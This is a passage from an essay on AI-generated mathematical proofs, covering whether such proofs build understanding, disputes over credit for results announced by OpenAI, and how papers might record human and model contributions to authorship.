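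The strongest reply is that a correct proof can be the start of understanding. Despite her complaints, Moshkovitz wrote that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens", and imagined a future in which people with creative ideas could have AI check them and carry them out. Alpöge admitted that it felt natural to see the Riemann proof as an end, but described it as "one dawn across science of something far greater". Tao's work on Nikodym sets is a small example of what they hope for. He improved on AlphaEvolve's construction by working out which parts of it mattered.

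That reply depends on people having the time and motivation to study the proofs. Hundreds of results arrived in one day, and a mathematician who spends a year explaining one of them may get less credit than whoever announced it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and exposition in future releases, and reports that the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians. Huxiu adds that this group has called for companies to disclose how they obtain their results and to fund verification. Disclosure and funding would help, but verifying a proof doesn't ensure that anyone understands it.

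The disputes over credit began before the October release. Harrison Dupré notes a controversy over credit for an earlier proof about fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September. Minzer's team then rushed out an unfinished paper because a rumour had turned seven years of work into a race. A company that announces a stronger theorem can overshadow such work even if the weaker proof came first and is easier to learn from.

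Mathematicians also disagree about whose name belongs on an AI proof. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that by late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

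Each way of assigning credit leaves something out. Listing only people can hide the fact that a model found the main idea. Crediting a company includes the engineers who trained the model and whoever chose the problems, but doesn't show which of them, if any, understood the proof. Naming Claude gives readers more information about where the ideas came from, but an author is also expected to take responsibility for mistakes and decide whether to withdraw a false theorem, which a model can't do.

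Papers could separate these roles in two statements. One would name the people who vouch for the result and will correct it if necessary. The other would record which model produced the proof, who chose the problem and wrote the prompts, how many attempts failed, and what checked the successful one. Readers would then know what Claude had done, even if they disagreed about whether it should be called an author.
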